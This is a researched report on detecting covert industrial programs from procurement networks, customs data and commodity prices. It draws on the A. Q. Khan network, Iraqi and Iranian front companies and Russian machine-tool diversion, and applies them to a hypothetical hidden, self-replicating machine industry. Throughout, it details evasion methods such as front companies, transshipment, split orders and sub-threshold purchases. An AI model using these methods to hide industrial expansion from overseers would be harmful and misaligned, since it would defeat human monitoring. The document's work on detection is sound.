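# Detecting covert industrial growth through procurement networks, trade data and commodity prices

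## What is covert industrial growth, and why would buying reveal it?

Covert industrial growth is an expansion of factories, machines or materials production that a government, company or other organisation hides from outsiders. The organisation may conceal the plant itself, or run it openly and lie about its purpose. Either way, it needs metals, machine tools, electronics and energy. If it cannot make any of these itself, it has to buy them from suppliers, who keep records of their sales. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors reconstructed Iraq's secret nuclear program partly by checking Iraqi statements against its suppliers' records.

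A secret uranium enrichment plant is the classic case. It raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 by passing uranium gas through large numbers of centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, reviewed past nuclear procurement and concluded that few states had succeeded without foreign help, and that enrichment had generally needed more of it than separating plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Illicit Trade Networks* describes the same reliance on outside supply in covert missile and conventional arms programs. In the late 1980s, Iraq's centrifuge engineers knew they could not make the parts accurately enough, so they set out to buy finished parts for 50 centrifuges, the machinery to make more at home, and enough raw materials and parts for a few thousand.

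A machine industry would take that plan much further. In such an industry, machines run production and build more machines like themselves, with few or no human workers. It grows from a seed factory, the first, small set of such machines, and its doubling time is how long its total mass of machines takes to double. None exists yet, so the estimates of its speed are calculations. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used American data on what 402 industries buy from one another, and found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. The essay *The industrial explosion* also gives a doubling time of about a year for robot factories that use present-day physical technology, and reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

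Binder's figure describes a whole economy that produces all its own inputs. A hidden seed factory would not have that range of internal suppliers. Its closure is the share of its parts and materials, by mass, that it makes itself. This would presumably start well below 100 percent, and the factory would have to get the rest from outside.

Early concealment matters because exponential growth adds most of the final size at the end. An industry that doubles ten times ends up 1,024 times as large as it began, with half of that size coming from the last doubling and seven-eighths from the last three. If outsiders notice the industry at 1 percent of its eventual size, about 6.6 doublings remain, compared with about 3.3 if they notice at 10 percent. The owner can therefore halve the warning time by hiding growth that amounts to less than a tenth of the final total. If the industry doubles every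 year, outsiders lose more than three years of warning, and Binder points out that a head start of even two years means four times the production.

### The path of one order

Machine tools cut or form metal into precise shapes, and the more capable ones follow programmed instructions, which is called computer numerical control. They are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses, and exporting them often requires a licence. Either kind of hidden program would want them early. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Involved in Scheme to Export Dual-Use High Precision Jig Grinder* describes an order that investigators followed closely. A company in Russia wanted a jig grinder, a high-precision grinding machine, from a factory in Connecticut.

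Outsiders can see the customer's own paperwork, such as a specification and a purchase order, only if someone leaks or seizes it. They can usually start tracing a purchase only at the front company, a firm that buys for a customer and conceals the customer's identity. The grinder scheme used several firms. BY Trade, in Estonia, brokered the sale in April 2019 with money that the Russian company had wired to it. It bought the machine from Sapphire Universal, in Latvia, and CNC Weld, also in Latvia, posed as the final user. Firms like these leave entries in company registers, which are often public, and contracts and invoices, which normally only the parties see. Albright notes that a front company may be a post-office box or a real manufacturer. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge program, put a front company's commission at 15 to 25 percent of the original price.

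The supplier learns the most about the goods. It holds the enquiry, the drawings, the quotation and usually a statement naming the end user. In August 2019 one of the men who ran CNC Weld travelled to Connecticut and told the sellers that the grinder was for his own firm. A supplier with the right expertise can check such a claim against the specification, but it may prefer to make the sale. In 1987 Iraqi officials asked the German companies Degussa and Leybold for a foundry, supposedly to process tungsten. According to the Iraqi who led the delegation, the companies' representatives said they knew the equipment was not for peaceful purposes, then offered to help with cover stories. Iraq turned down their bid of about $120 million, partly for fear of exposure, and later bought foundry equipment piecemeal from several countries, so each later seller had less evidence of its purpose.

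An export licence is a government permit to send particular goods abroad. To apply for one, the exporter tells a licensing office what the goods are, who will receive them and what the buyer says they are for. The grinder needed a licence for Russia but not for the European Union, so the conspirators named a Latvian end user and left the licensing office no application to check.

Banks know who paid whom, how much and when, but often little else. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, collected evasion cases from its members in *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025). FATF warns that wire transfers typically carry little information about their purpose, and that open-account trade, in which the seller ships first and collects payment later, gives a bank no information about the goods. A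 bank that finances the trade may also see shipping papers. Banks can report odd payments to a national financial intelligence unit, and these reports sometimes lead to convictions. FIU-Nederland's *Conviction for sanctions evasion through the export of dual-use goods* describes a Dutch case that began with such a report.

A payment record that doesn't say what was bought can still be informative when combined with another record. *War Machine* (2024), by the American nonprofit C4ADS, traces machine tools into Russia through trade, company and tax records. On 25 May 2023, a little-known Moscow firm, Avbis, imported a German machining centre with a declared value of 67.8 million roubles. Four days later, a machine-tool distributor with many past customers in the arms industry paid Avbis 75.7 million roubles, about 12 percent more, for goods or services that the financial records do not specify.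 C4ADS infers that Avbis may have imported the machine on the distributor's behalf. The timing and amounts are consistent with this, but the possible link would not have been apparent from either record alone.

Next, a freight forwarder arranges transport. Its files include the bill of lading, in which the carrier acknowledges receiving the cargo and names the sender, recipient and destination. The bill can be read by the forwarder, the carrier, the trading parties and any bank that holds it as security for a loan. Investigators value these files. Duane Morris' *Arrest and raids related to machinery exports to Russia* reports that in November 2025, German authorities investigating the export of five machine tools worth €1.7 million searched a forwarder's premises as well as the exporter's.

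Forwarders also handle transshipment, which means sending goods through a third country on the way to their final destination. Honest traders do this routinely, but it also lets smugglers replace a shipment's documents. FATF describes a machine tool that in 2020 passed through three European countries and then the Middle East before reaching Iran, with its documents changed along the way. In October, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reported that prosecutors allege a similar route for AI servers, through Malaysia and Singapore to China.

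Customs offices record each shipment's sender, recipient, weight, value and declared destination, along with an HS code, the number that classifies the goods. The HS has more than 5,000 six-digit commodity groups, which cover over 98 percent of the merchandise in international trade, according to the World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?* The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere, and countries add their own after them. For example, the shipments to a Russian importer in UNITED24 Media's *German Engineering for Russia's Army* carry the ten-digit code 8457109008, for numerically controlled metalworking machines. Customs officers can read the full declarations, while outsiders can get shipment-level records for some countries, including Turkey and Russia. Those records made the C4ADS study possible.

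C4ADS used those records to follow what looks like a single German machine:

| Date in 2023 | Entry in the trade records | Weight | Declared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | A Turkish firm imports a five-axis machining centre from Germany | 8,735 kg | about $135,000 |
| 26 June | A related Turkish firm exports a five-axis machining centre; Turkish records give the destination as Kazakhstan | 8,500 kg | about $155,000 |
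| 7 July | Avbis, in Moscow, imports a five-axis machining centre from the second Turkish firm | 8,240 kg | about $673,000 |

The dates, the type of machine and the linked owners make it reasonable to infer diversion to Russia, and C4ADS makes no stronger claim. However, the two later entries give no model name. The weights differ by about 3 percent at each step, and the value more than quadruples between Turkey and Moscow, which could reflect a steep markup, a false declaration or a different machine.

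American and Latvian authorities intercepted the jig grinder in Riga, and the courts later ordered the forfeiture of about $826,000 connected with the purchase. The department did not explain in its announcements what first drew attention to the scheme, so the case is better evidence of which records an order creates than of which record reveals it.

### Transactions, trade statistics and prices

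Someone looking for a hidden program can work with single transactions, with trade statistics that add up thousands of them, or with market prices.

A single transaction is the most specific trace, because it can identify a firm, a machine and a date. The detector compares it with the buyer's declared line of business, lists of controlled goods, and designations, which are governments' public listings of people and firms under sanctions. As with the machining centres, the detector can also look for other records of the same item. Ordinary commerce creates noise, because honest firms also use brokers, buy second-hand machines, ship through Turkey and make mistakes on forms.

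Most commerce is ordinary, so the base rate, the share of all transactions that are illicit, is low. Suppose it is one in 10,000, and a test flags nine in ten illicit shipments but only one in a hundred legitimate ones. Among 100,000 shipments, it would flag nine illicit ones and about 1,000 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but the same imbalance arises with any rare offence, and investigators have to clear the honest firms by hand.

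Buyers can also split an order so that no single purchase looks strange. *Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, a paper from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argues that existing export controls miss such purchases because they check records one at a time. It proposes comparing whole networks instead. Each company becomes a point and each shipment a line between two points, and software estimates how many changes would turn one network into another. A group of firms whose trade closely resembles that of a known smuggling network would then merit investigation, even if every invoice seemed innocent. The work was preliminary, and the method depends on someone having collected the shipment records in one place.

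Trade statistics have broad coverage but don't name buyers or sellers. They report how much one country sent another under each HS code in a month or a year. An analyst can compare a figure with its own past, with the importing country's plausible civilian needs, or with the partner's figure for the same flow, a method called mirror statistics. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes a related use of customs data, to track key components for large AI computing facilities. Noise comes from broad codes that group controlled and harmless machines together, from differences in how countries value and date shipments, and from real changes in trade. For example, C4ADS found that Russian imports of Chinese machine tools soared after February 2022. That surge was publicly visible and had a known explanation, since sanctions had pushed other countries' manufacturers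 out of the market. A hidden buyer's orders could be part of such a surge without noticeably changing it. The figures also omit smuggled goods that are never declared.

Prices are public, and a buyer's demand affects them even if the buyer lies on a form. The detector compares the market price with the price expected from known supply and ordinary demand, and looks for a gap that no known event explains. Strikes, tariffs, speculation and stockpiling also produce gaps, and a price doesn't show who is buying. The buyer also has to be large relative to the market to have a noticeable effect. Binder expects that investors in an automated economy would at first outbid everyone else for machinery and push up the prices of physical goods, but he is describing an open rush of capital across a whole economy. One seed factory ordering a few dozen machine tools would be unlikely to move any price, and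 if it ordered during such a rush, the rush would hide its orders.

Going by the program's size alone, transactions should be the first trace, because even the first purchase creates one, while statistics and prices change only as the program grows. But a record can sit in a file for years before anyone understands what it means. The grinder investigation began close to the sale, judging by an official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *European Nationals and Entities Indicted on Charges of Violating U.S. Laws*, who described it in 2022 as a three-year investigation. That scheme failed, though, and orders that get through produce no court documents. C4ADS published its findings on the machines of mid-2023 in June 2024, by which time a machine industry with a one-year doubling time would have roughly doubled. So it also matters which trace someone would recognise first, and how many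 doublings would be left by then.

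## What exposed the A. Q. Khan network?

Informants did the most to expose the A. Q. Khan network. Khan's suppliers had been producing invoices and export papers since 1975, and several officials who saw them drew the right conclusion at the time. But American and British agents inside the network uncovered its largest sale, a complete enrichment plant for Libya. These records are still worth following because Pakistan obtained a great deal after outsiders became suspicious.

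### Centrifuge parts from Europe

In 1972 Khan, a metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium for power stations. His job translating secret German centrifuge designs gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them (Breivik and Toft, *The A. Q. Khan network*, 2007). Dutch intelligence was already watching him because he asked technical questions unrelated to his work. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that he also took contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

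Pakistan had started buying from such companies four months earlier. Two Dutch firms delivered 6,200 unfinished tubes for rotors, the spinning parts of a centrifuge, made of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. The Dutch government knew about the order and asked the firms not to fill it, but it had no export ban it could use to stop them, and the firms thought the order was too big to turn down.

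British officials faced a similar problem with inverters, which change the frequency of an electricity supply. Centrifuge motors need a far higher frequency than the mains provides. In 1976 the British government learnt that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from the Swindon factory of Emerson, an American company, supposedly for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. The British embassy in Washington later admitted that officials had reason to suspect a centrifuge plant but saw no legal way to stop the sale and took no action. Locke (1978), in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, passed this on to a State Department colleague on 28 March because Pakistan had asked Emerson for more inverters. The new specification had strengthened suspicion in London. Locke told the British that the United States had no information about any Pakistani centrifuge work. According to Laufer's chronology,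 Khan's plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium one week later.

An archive's summary of a Foreign Office file, *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), describes a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters that Emerson refused to abandon. Frank Allaun, a member of Parliament, had warned the Department of Trade about the inverters. Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, shows that on 21 July he also asked about inverters that a German company, TEAM, had bought for Pakistan. Five days later, the trade secretary told him that Emerson would have needed a licence only if the export control order had covered its equipment (Hansard, 1978). After ministers had assured him that Emerson's order had nothing to do with weapons, Allaun told Parliament that a consignment had left Tilbury docks in August (Hansard, 1979). The government brought inverters with outputs of 600 to 2,000 hertz under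 control on 9 November 1978, roughly two years after officials had first suspected their purpose, and by then, according to Allaun in Hansard, a third of the order had already gone.

British officials doubted that the ban would stop Pakistan for long. According to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), the customer already had similar inverters from an earlier contract, trained engineers, and enough design information for an ordinary electronics manufacturer to copy the inverters. In *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), officials also discussed the risk that Pakistan would take its order to another country, so they drew up a list of possible suppliers and proposed approaching other governments.

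The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls on nuclear goods, listed specifically nuclear equipment but not dual-use goods such as inverters, so Britain and the United States had to ask for help case by case. The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) reports about 300 such American requests by August 1981. An American official who reviewed the campaign that month judged it relatively successful against enrichment. For example, it had stopped an order for French centrifuge bellows, though only after 1,000 had gone through. West Germany, whose diplomats considered their existing controls more than adequate, halted its inverter exports only after repeated requests.

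The campaign probably delayed Pakistan, though it's hard to say by how much. Kahuta was not fully operational until 1984, but Breivik and Toft attribute that to technical problems that purchases could not solve, and to political pressure for speed, which led to shortcuts and centrifuges that broke down.

### From buying to selling

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan's program needed. According to Breivik and Toft, Western intelligence services noticed the excess but couldn't explain it, because they wrongly assumed that he was working only for Pakistan.

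Khan had surplus goods to sell because Pakistan was replacing its P-1 centrifuge, which had an aluminium rotor, with the faster P-2, which had a maraging steel rotor. His suppliers and their shipping routes through Dubai could also serve other buyers. According to Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux?*, a 2023 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Iran was the first major customer, and North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000.

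The methods of payment gave banks little to report. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) reports the account of Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became Khan's chief organiser. He told police that Iran had paid for two containers of used centrifuges with about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. North Korea may have paid with missile technology, but Laufer treats this as a suspicion because investigators never established the details.

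Khan was open about his willingness to sell. His laboratory published technical papers on centrifuges from 1987. In 1999 the Pakistani government advertised its procedures for exporting nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. The following year, the laboratory's staff handed out brochures for nuclear equipment at an arms fair in Karachi. These activities were good evidence that Pakistan had something to sell, but they did not identify a buyer or a shipment.

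### A million parts for Libya

In September 2000 Libya received two P-2 centrifuges as demonstration models and ordered components for 10,000 more. Each machine had about 100 different components, so the network had to supply roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), estimate that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year.

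The network divided parts among workshops according to the materials and machines each part required. Turkish workshops assembled motors, power supplies and magnets. A South African firm made the piping that would carry uranium gas in and out of the centrifuges. Libya was to have its own factory, Workshop 1001, with machine tools from or through Spain and Italy, to make replacements and any parts the network couldn't get elsewhere. Some parts crossed several borders before they were finished. Motor housings, for instance, were machined in Switzerland from aluminium supplied by a Singapore dealer, then sent to Turkey, where a workshop installed the motors.

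Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, made stationary aluminium parts at Shah Alam in Malaysia. It belonged to a Malaysian oil-services group and had about 30 permanent staff. Tahir gave it a one-off order, ostensibly for the oil and gas industry in Dubai, and sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to set up production. Tinner equipped the factory with computer-controlled machine tools, mostly British and French. The staff noticed that he took back each drawing once a part was finished, and many of them said he also erased the copies on the computer. They accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

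The order was small given its purpose. Police valued it at 13 million Malaysian ringgit, which matches the $3.4 million that company officials gave, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005). Laufer puts the contract at $13 million, probably by mistaking ringgit for dollars. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that SCOPE supplied 15 percent of the components destined for Libya, so even a full audit of the factory would have revealed only a fraction of the Libyan plant.

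Its aluminium came from Bikar Metal, the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The Royal Malaysia Police counted 300 tonnes of tubes and bars and concluded that they were not controlled goods. The Institute for Science and International Security later obtained hundreds of the supplier's papers and published a sample as *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). A June 2002 invoice in the sample, addressed to Tinner at SCOPE, contradicts the police conclusion because it includes tubes in a stronger alloy for P-1 rotors. Such tubes are on dual-use control lists and usually need a licence.

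Otherwise the papers look like normal business. In March 2002 the dealer asked for a discount because about a fifth of its tube deliveries were of poor quality, and SCOPE supplied drawings of the faults. One delivery note lists a tube 2.3 metres long and 212 millimetres across, with walls 22 millimetres thick. SCOPE would cut it into two centrifuge casings. Such a tube weighs about 80 kilograms, so casings for 10,000 centrifuges would take about 400 tonnes. Anyone with the centrifuge design could have worked out from the tonnage that SCOPE was buying for thousands of machines, but it would have suggested only a busy workshop to anyone else.

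SCOPE sent the finished parts to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. Police also found a delivery note dated August 2002 for goods that were addressed to Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai but that Tinner had redirected to another firm there. They found no document showing that SCOPE had shipped anything to Libya, so the factory's papers alone would have led a customs officer only as far as Dubai.

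### What the agents added

On 4 October 2003, American and Italian authorities had the German-owned ship BBC China stop at Taranto, in southern Italy, on its way from Dubai to Libya. By one account that Salisbury cites, they gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. They removed five containers, which held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The police inventory lists nine types of part and more than 25,000 pieces, including 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings. The identical counts suggest sets of parts for one product, but aren't enough to identify it.

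The authorities could name the containers because they had been following the network for years. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, noted in April 2000 that someone was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, and that Khan was involved. By that September it reported that the network was expanding to mass-produce centrifuge components, and by March 2002 it knew of production in Malaysia. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, later said that "our spies penetrated the network", according to VOA. Commercial records helped once the agencies knew whose to look for, and British intelligence later identified some of the network's banks and shipping companies.

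One of the agents may have been Tinner. Some reports date his work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001, but Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship to 2003. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that he was still insisting on good aluminium in March 2002, which suggests he was then trying to make working centrifuge parts. If the prosecutors are right, the early reports on Malaysia came from someone else.

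The parts were hard to recognise without inside knowledge. Malaysian police showed photographs of them to experts at the country's Atomic Energy Licensing Board and its nuclear research institute, who could not positively identify them as centrifuge components. The board replied that the parts could fit "many industrial or home components" and that it would need to see much more of the assembly. The Malaysian government had reason to welcome that answer, since the prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company, and American officials reportedly doubted that the firm had been so innocent. The photographs also gave the experts less information than the parts and their drawings would have. Still, the parts included no rotors, and an ordinary customs officer would have had less information than the board did.

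Intelligence was hard to use openly because the governments that held it didn't want to reveal where it came from. Salisbury explains that the seizure gave the United States and Britain physical proof to show the Libyans without exposing some of their sources. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons program in December 2003. Its disclosures and Tahir's interrogation gave investigators the names they needed to find invoices and delivery notes in other countries. Most of the published paper trail was therefore assembled after the network was exposed.

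The agencies had also delayed acting so they could learn more about the network and its other customers. Three years passed between the British report of mass production and the seizure. The delay did little harm because Libya was slow to use what it bought, and much of the equipment had barely been unpacked. A machine industry that doubled every year would have grown eightfold in that time, so an agency that waited as long would face a much larger problem.

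### What the searchers missed

The BBC China also carried centrifuge parts made in Turkey, which Albright and Hinderstein say the authorities failed to intercept. According to Laufer's chronology, a container of P-2 parts from the ship reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, reported its arrival. Tahir claimed that he also sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, without trouble. The agencies seem to have known which Malaysian boxes to look for, but to have known much less about the Turkish supply line.

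The South African branch was a much bigger gap. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* (2004), the branch began over dinner in Dubai in late 1999, when Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, an engineer from Johannesburg, whether he could supply piping. Wisser passed the job to Johan Meyer, whose company, Tradefin, spent three years building a two-storey, 200-ton steel system to feed uranium gas through 1,000 centrifuges. An official valued it at about $33 million. Meyer's lawyer said the work stood in an open part of the factory, where visitors could see it. In 2003 Meyer's workers tested the system, took it apart and packed it into 11 shipping containers.

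The network left traces in South Africa. Meyer received payments from Tahir and prepaid shipments of instruments from abroad. In 2003 another payment reached his South African bank account, and Wisser told German police that an alarmed Meyer had said it came from Libya. Trade records also listed a specialised lathe that Gulf Technical Industries had sent to Tradefin in late 2000 to make rotors. Tradefin sent it back a year later because, according to the lawyer, the steel for the rotors wasn't available in South Africa.

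American investigators found that lathe in Libya, along with import and export records that led back to Tradefin. In December 2003 they asked the South African government to look into the firm. South African police found evidence only of the lathe's arrival and return. The piping had no export record because it had never left the country, and the containers stayed in a corner of the factory until police raided the factory on 1 September 2004. Wisser had meanwhile urged Meyer to melt everything down, but Meyer refused, which is largely why investigators had a case.

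The inside source was misleading in this case. In February 2004 the Royal Malaysia Police had reported, apparently relying on Tahir, that one of Khan's associates had tried and failed to buy pipes in South Africa. Anyone who believed this had no reason to search for the pipes. The lathe's shipping papers pointed to the correct factory, but investigators obtained them only after Libya had opened its program.

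Libya also gave an incomplete account. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, that it had decided in 1995 to seek Khan's help with enrichment. Members of the network contradicted this, and the inspectors eventually established that the contact had begun about a decade earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

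### Government inaction and dispersed manufacture

Albright and Hinderstein argue that the United States and its allies had many hints but too often put other priorities first. The record from the 1970s and 1980s supports this view. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so they could keep watching him. In 1979 Washington cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment program, then waived the sanctions from 1981 to 1989 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. He got the conviction overturned because he had never properly received the summons, and prosecutors didn't retry him.

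Breivik and Toft report that authorities had already investigated or convicted most of the network's 1990s middlemen for supplying Pakistan's nuclear program in the 1980s. Germany had also revoked the export privileges of Wisser's company over nuclear-related shipments to South Africa. Comparing the people behind new orders with a list of old suspects would have taken little effort and no centrifuge expertise. It might not have caught SCOPE, a new supplier, but it could have drawn attention to some of the people around it.

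Governments did not always have the legal power to act. Britain in 1976, and the Netherlands in the case of the rotor tubes, had no law that covered the goods. This is only a partial excuse, because Britain changed its rules within eight months once officials had decided to press the matter. A better defence is that the early evidence concerned a man buying for Pakistan, and governments could know that well without knowing that he had begun to sell. When inspectors found an Iraqi memo in 1995 describing an offer of help from Khan, they couldn't establish whether it was authentic, and Iraqi officials had suspected a sting. The hints that proved correct are also easier to pick out in hindsight, and the same agencies presumably had many others on file that led nowhere.

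Dispersed manufacture better explains why export controls did not stop the Libyan order. The controls mostly covered finished nuclear equipment and a limited set of sensitive materials and machines, whereas a typical workshop imported metal, made one kind of part and sent it to Dubai with false papers about the end user. Breivik and Toft add that the network ordered goods just below the specifications or quantities that required a licence. A country's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could even help smugglers, because companies in South Africa and Turkey, both members, could receive goods from other members with almost no checks on how they would use them.

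Dispersal doesn't explain why Tradefin went unnoticed, though, because people with experience of South Africa's old nuclear program assembled one large, recognisable system there at a single site. Dispersal also didn't free the network from every control. South African engineers could make the piping but had no maraging steel for rotors, and the parts from the BBC China included no rotors. Libya might have had to make its own in Workshop 1001, or wait. A centrifuge missing one of its 100 components can't enrich uranium, so controls on a few hard-to-make inputs can delay a program even when most of its purchases go unnoticed.

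Splitting the work had another drawback for Khan because it involved more people. By March 2006 the IAEA had identified 30 companies in 30 countries with some part in the network. Most of their employees probably didn't know what they were making, but each workshop needed someone who did, and intelligence agencies could recruit such people. If a machine industry made more of its own parts with few human workers, agencies would have fewer people to recruit. It would still need people to place its early orders, at least while its suppliers expected to deal with a person.

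The two explanations fit different parts of the history. Governments had enough evidence in the 1970s to obstruct Pakistan sooner, but mostly chose not to or took too long to change their laws. With Libya, the public record contains no case of a bank, supplier or customs office raising the alarm before the intelligence agencies did. That record comes largely from the agencies and governments that took credit for the success, so it may omit an early tip from a company.

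In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that all its members should adopt catch-all controls, which let a government block an unlisted item if it might be intended for a nuclear weapons program. These controls would have helped Britain in 1976, when officials already suspected what the inverters were for. They would probably have done little about the aluminium for SCOPE, because a licensing office has to suspect the buyer before it can use them. Albright and Hinderstein therefore also wanted governments to report more of their dual-use exports and imports to the IAEA, so that its analysts could connect purchases that looked harmless to each country separately.

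## What has enforcement revealed about Iran's front companies?

Enforcement has revealed a lot about how Iran buys abroad and, where the goods were specialised, roughly what they were for. It has revealed less about quantities and has seldom led to the building where Iran used the goods. Iran got much of its early centrifuge technology from Khan, but it has also run its own front companies since the 1980s, so the record covers about four decades. The record includes only cases that somebody caught and chose to publish, which limits what we can conclude from it.

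### From an order to a case

A supplier's staff are usually the first who could suspect a buyer. *Red Flags in Real Cases* (Esau, 2023) explains what American law requires of them. Government departments publish lists of warning signs, or "red flags", such as an abrupt change in what a customer buys. An exporter that notices one must investigate the order, and banks must report suspicious payments. Staff can't escape liability by avoiding asking where the goods will end up.

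A suspicious supplier can turn the order down. In about 1990, Sharif University of Technology in Tehran asked a European company to quote prices for goods it indicated were for nuclear research and uranium enrichment. The company declined for fear of breaking export laws, according to Albright and Brannan in *The Physics Research Center Telexes*. A refusal helps investigators only if the company reports it to them, because otherwise the buyer can try another supplier with a more convincing story.

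When a licensing office refuses a licence, it still has the buyer's name, the specification and the stated use on file. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify one another of refusals so that a buyer can't just try the next country. But the buyer also learns from a refusal that it needs to change the specification or the name on the order.

Officials can also test the cover story directly by visiting the stated end user to see whether the goods are there, but only if the host government lets them in. Inside Iran, the IAEA has done most of these checks.

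A seizure gives investigators the goods, which an expert can measure, and their shipping papers. When the United States can't seize a cargo, it sometimes puts the ship on its sanctions list. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Disrupts Iran's Transnational Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* (2025) describes one such ship, the bulk carrier Shun Kai Xing. The department listed it that June while it was trying to carry a computer-controlled machine tool to Iran's defence industry. The tool makes fibre-optic gyroscopes, which help guide missiles and drones. By November the ship had been renamed Honestar, was not registered in any country and was trying to sail under false flags.

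Prosecutors can demand emails and bank statements, and they have to prove their case in court, as with the jig grinder in Latvia. They also have to get hold of the defendants, and many of Iran's buyers live in Iran, the Gulf or China. For these people the usual last step is designation, which doesn't require a trial. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes any property they have within American reach and bars Americans from dealing with them. The freeze automatically extends to companies in which they own half or more. OFAC's announcements name the people, the goods and the customer but seldom explain how the government knows, so a designation is harder for outsiders to check than a conviction.

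### How one firm leads to the next

The Treasury's November 2025 announcement shows unusually clearly how investigators get from one name to another. It begins with a known customer, Parchin Chemical Industries, which handles chemical imports for Iran's military and was designated by OFAC in 2008. Three men bought for Parchin under the name "MVM partnership". One of them, Marco Klinge, was the contact for a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, a director of a company in India and chief executive of another in Germany. A second partner chaired two Iranian companies, one of which had received sebacic acid, used to make propellant additives, from another Emirati firm. A single customer led to three people and six companies in four countries, mostly through directorships that company registers record.

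Payments can connect firms that share no directors. Ma Jie, a businessman in China who looked after the affairs of the Iranian drone engine maker Mado, owned two trading companies in Hong Kong. Seven Turkish companies had paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars, and one of Ma's companies had paid another Hong Kong firm more than $450,000 for aluminium castings and spark plug caps, parts an engine builder could use. Several of the Turkish firms have names that refer to food, textiles or tourism, which makes them odd partners for a company buying engine parts. OFAC designated all of them.

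Each further link is weaker evidence than the one before. A company-formation agent may register hundreds of unrelated firms at one address, and a Turkish textile trader might have an honest reason to pay a company in Hong Kong. The U.S. Treasury didn't explain how it ruled out an honest reason for the payment.

Names from earlier procurement are useful too, as they could have been with Khan's middlemen. Albright and Brannan traced Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi-Zavareh, who ran Iran's Physics Research Center around 1990, to an Iranian missile organisation in the 1980s. He had worked there with trading companies in Europe and the United States, and he kept using some of them at the Center.

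### The Physics Research Center telexes

The Physics Research Center is the best-documented of the early Iranian buyers. Iran set it up in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, officially to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents, according to Iran Watch's *Physics Research Center (PHRC)*. The Institute for Science and International Security later obtained about 1,600 of the center's telexes from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Telexes were typed messages sent over a dial-up network in which each machine had its own number.

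The telexes concern equipment for gas centrifuges, uranium conversion and heavy water production, as well as computer codes that could help design a weapon. Many of the orders came from Sharif University's purchasing department, which gave suppliers an educational reason for the sale. In 1991 the university's head, Ali Akbar Salehi, who later became Iran's foreign minister, signed a letter assuring a European supplier that students would use its goods for teaching or research. When the supplier couldn't collect its money from the Frankfurt branch of Iran's Bank Sepah, the branch sent its questions to Shahmoradi at the center's telex number, not to the university. Albright and Brannan infer that the center was the real buyer.

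The center also ordered a minicomputer through a second university and had a shipment of ceramic balls for the chemical industry addressed to Kala Naft, a purchasing company for the oil sector. Albright and Brannan suspect in *Telexes* that the center used the company's name without its involvement. Britain and Japan sanctioned Kala Naft about ten years later. After journalists reported in 1993 that Sharif was buying for a secret centrifuge program, the center used the university less but kept buying under other names.

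Porter (2014), in *Misread Telexes Led Analysts to See Iran Nuclear Arms Programme*, argues that the whole inference was wrong. American, British, German and Israeli intelligence services had been sharing information on these purchases since the early 1990s, and the telexes helped to convince American analysts that Iran's military was after a bomb. In 2007 and 2008 Iran gave the IAEA a different account. Shahmoradi was also a professor at Sharif, it said, and departments had asked him to help them buy equipment:

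| Goods | Suspected use | Use that Iran documented |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum equipment | Enrichment or conversion | Student experiments with thin coatings |
| Ring magnets | Centrifuge bearings | Student experiments on induction |
| Balancing machine | Balancing centrifuge rotors | Mechanical engineering department |
| 45 cylinders of fluorine | Making uranium gas | Tests on plastic vessels |

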